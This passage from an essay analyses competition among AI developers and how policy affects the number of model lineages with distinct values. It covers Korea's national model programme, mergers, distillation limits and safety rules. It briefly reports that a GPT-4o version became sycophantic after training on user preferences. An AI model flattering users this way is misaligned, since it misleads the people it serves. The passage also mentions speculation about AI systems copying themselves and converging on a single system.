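Goldstein and Salib give a reason to think that user data has weakened as a source of increasing returns. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress then depends more on engineers who can build good virtual environments for practice than on a large stock of user conversations. Too much training on what users like can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic.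 User data might matter again for physical work such as an electrician's, where a model would have to learn from what happens on site. If a leading developer's own models start building the practice environments, automated research could replace user data as a source of increasing returns.

A limit on growth contributes to c, and so helps rivals survive, only if it holds a lineage back because that lineage is large. A chip shortage that slows all lineages equally takes the same amount off each growth rate and leaves their shares unchanged.

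### Niches

Plankton are an encouraging example of many species surviving fierce competition. The ocean contains a huge variety of them, although they all live on sunlight and their environment is much the same everywhere. In a keynote talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave three reasons why a single best species hasn't replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything. Each species also creates openings for others by its presence. And when one species becomes very common, others evolve to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this last effect frequency-dependent selection, and c represents the same effect in the model above.

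AI developers face some similar limits. A small model that translates cheaply can't also do the hardest programming, and different developers led in different fields on OpenRouter in 2025. But unlike a plankton species, which can't turn itself into ten others, a developer with a good general model can fine-tune it for ten niches and run as many copies as its chips allow. Millidge points out that the difficulty of coordination kept ancient empires from growing indefinitely. Their rulers had to rely on generals who might try to replace them, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. He concedes that everything may eventually, and irreversibly, converge on a single system. A reader of the published talk similarly objected that an AI with more chips makes more copies of itself to go after more resources.

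Distillation in AI is also an awkward parallel to frequency-dependent selection. The more successful a model is, the more companies want to copy it. Copying limits the developer's advantage but spreads the model's lineage through the market.

Models in different niches can have the same values. A translation model and a programming model, for example, could rank honesty, safety and autonomy identically. The niches useful as a hedge are those where customers choose a model for its judgement, as with the religious assistants described earlier or a model for people who put autonomy first.

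Specialised models also have trouble reaching customers. Quirke and colleagues blame the habit of using one interface for everything. Most of them work at Martian, a company with an interest in model routing. They propose a router that sends each request to the most suitable of many models. Independent "judge" models would guide it by rating accuracy, legality, ethics and so on. They support this with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, the theory that total output is highest when everyone specialises, even if one party is better at every task.

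Ricardo's argument about comparative advantage depends on the better party having limited time. A model can be copied, so its time is limited only by the chips available to run it. A specialized model can therefore survive against a better general model if it does its job with much less computing, since the chips it saves can be used for other work. A specialized model that is only slightly better at a task will keep that advantage only until the next general model appears.

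Quirke and colleagues also cite Condorcet's jury theorem to support using several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 80%. Judges trained on similar data would be closer to the second case, and a router that relied on them could send every request to models that share their biases. The market might then have many specialists, but whoever runs the router would control the choice of values.

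### Customers who want a second supplier

Some customers will pay to avoid depending on one company. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would withdraw its models from the programming tool Cursor from November. SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, and OpenAI could not be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract. Programmers who had used only OpenAI's models in Cursor had about two months to find a replacement, while those who also used another developer's models could continue with those.

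This kind of demand can be stabilising. As the leader grows, its customers have more to lose if it raises prices or cuts them off, so they should value an alternative more. Suppose a company would lose $10 million if its only supplier withdrew, and thinks there is a 2% chance of this each year. It should be willing to spend up to $200,000 a year to keep a second supplier ready.

Buying from a second supplier may not be enough to sustain a lineage. Most companies on Azure that used several models relied on one for more than 90% of their use. If customers who account for half the market's use each kept a tenth of their work with a second supplier, those suppliers together would get 5% of the market. Customers could do more by agreeing to minimum purchases, as Korean ministries or large banks might, but each has an incentive to leave that expense to the others.

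A customer that wants a backup model will prefer one that refuses the same requests and gives similar answers, because the customer's staff and software are adapted to the original. Demand for a second supplier can therefore support another company, and perhaps another lineage, while rewarding that company for imitating the leader's values. Two companies hosting the same open weights would satisfy many of these customers.

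### States that insist on their own models

A government can keep a lineage alive for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In June 2025, South Korea began a national competition to develop models that perform about 95% as well as the best in the world. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the competition started with five teams. The three remaining teams, from SK Telecom, LG and Upstage, are competing for two final places, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The winners get to use government-owned chips.

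The competition required models to be independent. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that teams could use open-source tools but had to train their models from scratch, with their own architectures, data and learning processes. Naver Cloud failed this requirement in January 2026 because its encoders, the components that turn video and sound into a form a language model can process, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The Asia Business Daily adds that Naver would have advanced on scores alone. A rule that protected independent origins thus removed one of the five competitors because of components that probably had little effect on the model's values.

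A state can also eliminate a lineage by choosing to support others. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the start-up Motif lost its place in the project in August although its model scored 47 on an independent index of ability, compared with 37, 35 and 31 for the three teams that stayed in. The ministry defended its weighting of the criteria, and it may have had good reasons, since a benchmark doesn't measure everything that matters. But the case shows that a lineage that depends on the state can lose its support even when its model scores higher than those of the teams that remain.

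The ministry's ethical criteria covered licences and transparency, and its main target was performance relative to the frontier. Neither gave teams a reason to develop models with distinctive values. If several governments copied this design, they would pay for separate lineages whose teams all aimed at the same benchmarks.

By autumn the ministry doubted that the original programme was enough. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that the gap with the leaders had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. The government has proposed a second programme for 2027, worth 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 Nvidia processors and 800 billion to training data,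 and that participating companies must match the government's investment.

If the leader's spending on a training run kept growing 3.1-fold a year from $130 million in 2023, as extrapolated earlier, a developer one year behind would need about $1.4 billion in 2027, $4.3 billion in 2028 and $13 billion in 2029. With $7 billion from the government and the companies together, Korea could pay for the first two but not the third. This estimate is rough, because the same chips can be used for several years, and research and staff also cost money. But it suggests that a middle-sized country has to keep increasing its contribution, accept a longer lag, or share the cost with others.

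Korea has also created a niche for a specialised model. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the government chose a group of 32 companies and institutions, led by Naver Cloud, to develop a national model for cybersecurity. The independence rule had earlier removed Naver Cloud from another programme. A specialised model with one reliable customer may well be easier to sustain than a national rival to the best general model.

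National models may be less independent than they look. About 83% of the proposed frontier budget would go on chips from one American company. NAVER Cloud (2026) says it trains its own model from scratch on its own infrastructure and data, but it also describes itself as a co-developer with Nvidia, and the two share suggestions for improving the architecture. The model could still have separate values, since data and later training shape values more than architecture does. But this dependence would leave the lineage vulnerable if Nvidia or the American government withdrew its help.

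Separating whole markets would protect lineages more strongly. If American models could not compete in China or Chinese models in America, the best lineage in each would survive however large the gap between them. Under the Cournot formula used earlier, separation increases the total number of developers when training is cheap relative to sales and reduces it when training is expensive. A market 100 times the size of the training cost has room for nine firms, but if it splits into two equal halves, each has room for six, or twelve in all. A market 16 times the training cost has room for three firms, but each half has room for only one, or two in all.

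Separation raises prices and reduces choice for customers, since each can reach only the firms on their own side. The world would have a hedge against one bloc's models going wrong, but people in that bloc couldn't switch to the other's. Separate markets also don't necessarily produce separate lineages, because developers may still train on outputs from the other side. Governments that can choose their country's lineage can also choose its values for political reasons. A reader who replied to Naam expected every country capable of building its own models to do so, and saw no reason to expect anything particularly good from it. The reader compared such diversity to a world with many kinds of weapons of mass destruction.

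### Mergers and control of distribution

A policy can help a weaker lineage by narrowing the gap in b, by raising c, or by guaranteeing it some customers. But many competition policies concern companies, and their effects on the number of lineages and value systems can differ greatly.

Regulators judge mergers mostly by market shares. In the earlier example of five equal companies, four have models with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the fifth has a model unlike the rest. If one of the four buys another and drops its model, the HHI rises from 2,000 to 2,800, and the effective number of value systems stays at about 1.7. If it buys the fifth company instead and drops that model, the HHI also rises to 2,800, but the effective number of value systems falls to about 1.2. An authority that cared about the diversity of values would treat the second merger as far worse. It might approve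 the purchase only if the buyer kept the unusual model going or published its weights.

Blocking a merger doesn't finance the developer that wanted to sell. If that developer can't pay for its next model, its lineage will fall behind whether or not someone buys the company. Merger law can also fail to cover deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, because Microsoft never bought the company.

The main current case concerns distribution. The American Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department is also examining Nvidia's other acquisitions, its investments and whether it has pressured customers. The inquiries may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase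 in the first half of 2027.

The deal alone would not change AI developers' market shares, so it would not affect an HHI for models. It matters because small developers need services like Hugging Face, which the Indian Express reports hosts over three million models and has 18 million developers as users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Critics reply that Nvidia could still make the hosted models run fastest on its own hardware. A rule requiring equal treatment would address the risk to small lineages more directly than banning the purchase, but somebody would have to enforce it for as long as the site remained important.

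### Easier switching and shared data

von Thun wants governments to require interoperability, so that people can move easily between AI agents, and to stop large technology companies from favouring their own agents on their platforms. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 already contains a rule of this type for messaging, under which WhatsApp has to exchange messages with rival services that request it. A similar rule for agents could let a user take their stored preferences and account connections to a new provider.

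Such a rule would weaken the increasing returns that come from network effects and make a lineage with unusual values easier to try. It could also reduce the number of developers. In the model of endogenous costs described earlier, the number of firms can never exceed γ/(γ − 1) when γ, the strength of customers' response to spending on quality, is above 1. If easier switching raised γ from 1.2 to 2, the limit would fall from six firms to two. Some inconvenience in switching protects small developers as well as large ones. The best rule for diversity would make it easy to choose a model for its character without making everyone move to whichever model had just come first in a ranking, though no law can separate these two effects precisely.

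von Thun also proposes that agents should have a legal duty to act in their users' interests. This would restrict one way in which a dominant company could abuse its position. It would do nothing for the number of lineages, and if regulators defined users' interests in detail, it might make agents more alike.

In September 2025, in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors access to some of its search index and data about how people use its search engine. An equivalent order for AI would reduce the advantage the leader gets from its users' data, though only slightly if Goldstein and Salib are right that such data now matter little. It might also reduce diversity, because a rival that trained on the leader's conversations would acquire some of the leader's values. Sharing only users' requests, without the answers, would keep most of the information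 about what people want and much less of the leader's judgement. The order would also need either users' consent or strong protection for private information.

### Public computing and open weights

Governments can give developers access to computing power, as Korea does. This lowers the cost of entry and can add lineages if recipients have to train from scratch. Otherwise, many will sensibly fine-tune an existing model, and the programme will add companies to an old lineage. The Naver case shows the drawback of a very strict condition. A rule aimed at values could be more selective, for instance by allowing borrowed vision and audio components while requiring an independent base language model and independent post-training data.

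How a government allocates chips also matters. A contest that gives chips to the highest scorers and removes the rest works like increasing returns, because the leading teams get more help. A government that wanted diversity would divide the chips more evenly and reward teams whose models differ from those already available. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would achieve much in any case, because private investment is already enormous and everyone is competing for the same few researchers. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is more competition, but it is weaker if the aim is a hedge, because private investors have little reason to pay for a lineage whose main benefit is insurance for everyone else.

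Policies that encourage open weights are the cheapest way to reduce concentration among companies, since anyone can then sell access to a good model. Their effect on lineages is mixed, because developers mostly build on one family, Qwen, and free models make it harder for other original developers to cover their costs. Open weights are more clearly useful when a developer leaves the market, because a public archive could keep the lineage's weights, constitution and training data. The old model would soon be too weak to compete, but a later developer could use these records to train similar values into a newer base model.

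### Limits on distillation

Limits on distillation present the hardest choice between having more companies and having more lineages. An effective ban would protect the income of original developers and make newcomers develop more of their own models, but it would also drive out newcomers that can't afford to do so.

In the earlier example of two original developers and six copiers, all with equal shares, a ban on copying would reduce the number of companies from eight to two. If the seven related models had a similarity of 0.6 to each other, the ban would raise the effective number of lineages only from 1.9 to 2. If their similarity were 0.3, it would lower the number from 3.1 to 2. A ban is therefore worth considering only when the copies are very close to the original, and even then the gain may be small compared with the loss of competitors. The case for a ban would be stronger if some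 of the six copiers could afford to train their own models instead.

A ban would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can yet tell reliably from a finished model which teacher model was used to train it. The ban would restrain companies that respect it and those whose records a court can demand, so it could shut down a small domestic developer while a foreign one carried on. It would also help the current leaders, who have the most to gain from describing any competitor's progress as theft.

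A narrower rule would require developers to disclose the models whose outputs they trained on. Customers and governments could then see when two suppliers had trained on outputs from the same model, and a buyer that wanted an independent second opinion could choose a supplier that had not. Developers that distill other models could stay in business under this rule. Some would probably lie, but false statements to customers are easier to punish than distillation is to detect.

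### Safety rules and agreements to slow down

Rules that require safety tests, documentation and security add to a developer's fixed cost F. In the Cournot example with room for nine firms, rules that added 20% to F would leave room for eight, and rules that doubled F would leave room for six. The increase falls hardest on a developer with unusual values and few customers.

Lawmakers can reduce this effect by applying the strictest duties only to the largest developers. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, places additional requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act uses a computing threshold instead, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A revenue threshold, unlike the EU's, protects small companies at the frontier, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.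 Public testing laboratories could spare small developers part of the expense without exempting them.

The content of the rules also affects the diversity of lineages. A ban on helping with biological weapons makes all models alike in one respect in which almost nobody wants them to differ. Detailed rules about how an AI should discuss politics, religion or family life would push every lineage towards one official set of values, even if they drove no company out of the market.

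An agreement among leading developers to slow down could help others keep up. Better training methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.8 each year. If the leaders stopped advancing for a year while methods continued to improve, a follower could match their best model for about 36% of what they spent on it. Followers would also be working toward a fixed level of performance, whereas without a pause the leaders' models keep improving.

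Who benefited from such an agreement would depend on its details. A limit on the size of everyone's training runs would narrow the gap between leaders and followers, but a licence that only the present leaders could obtain would close the market to new lineages. Leaders could also keep using their best models privately for research, so that the gap in released models shrank while the actual gap grew. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can break competition law unless a government authorises it. Authorities could approve it on condition that newcomers have access and that the limits depend on what a model can do, regardless of who built it.
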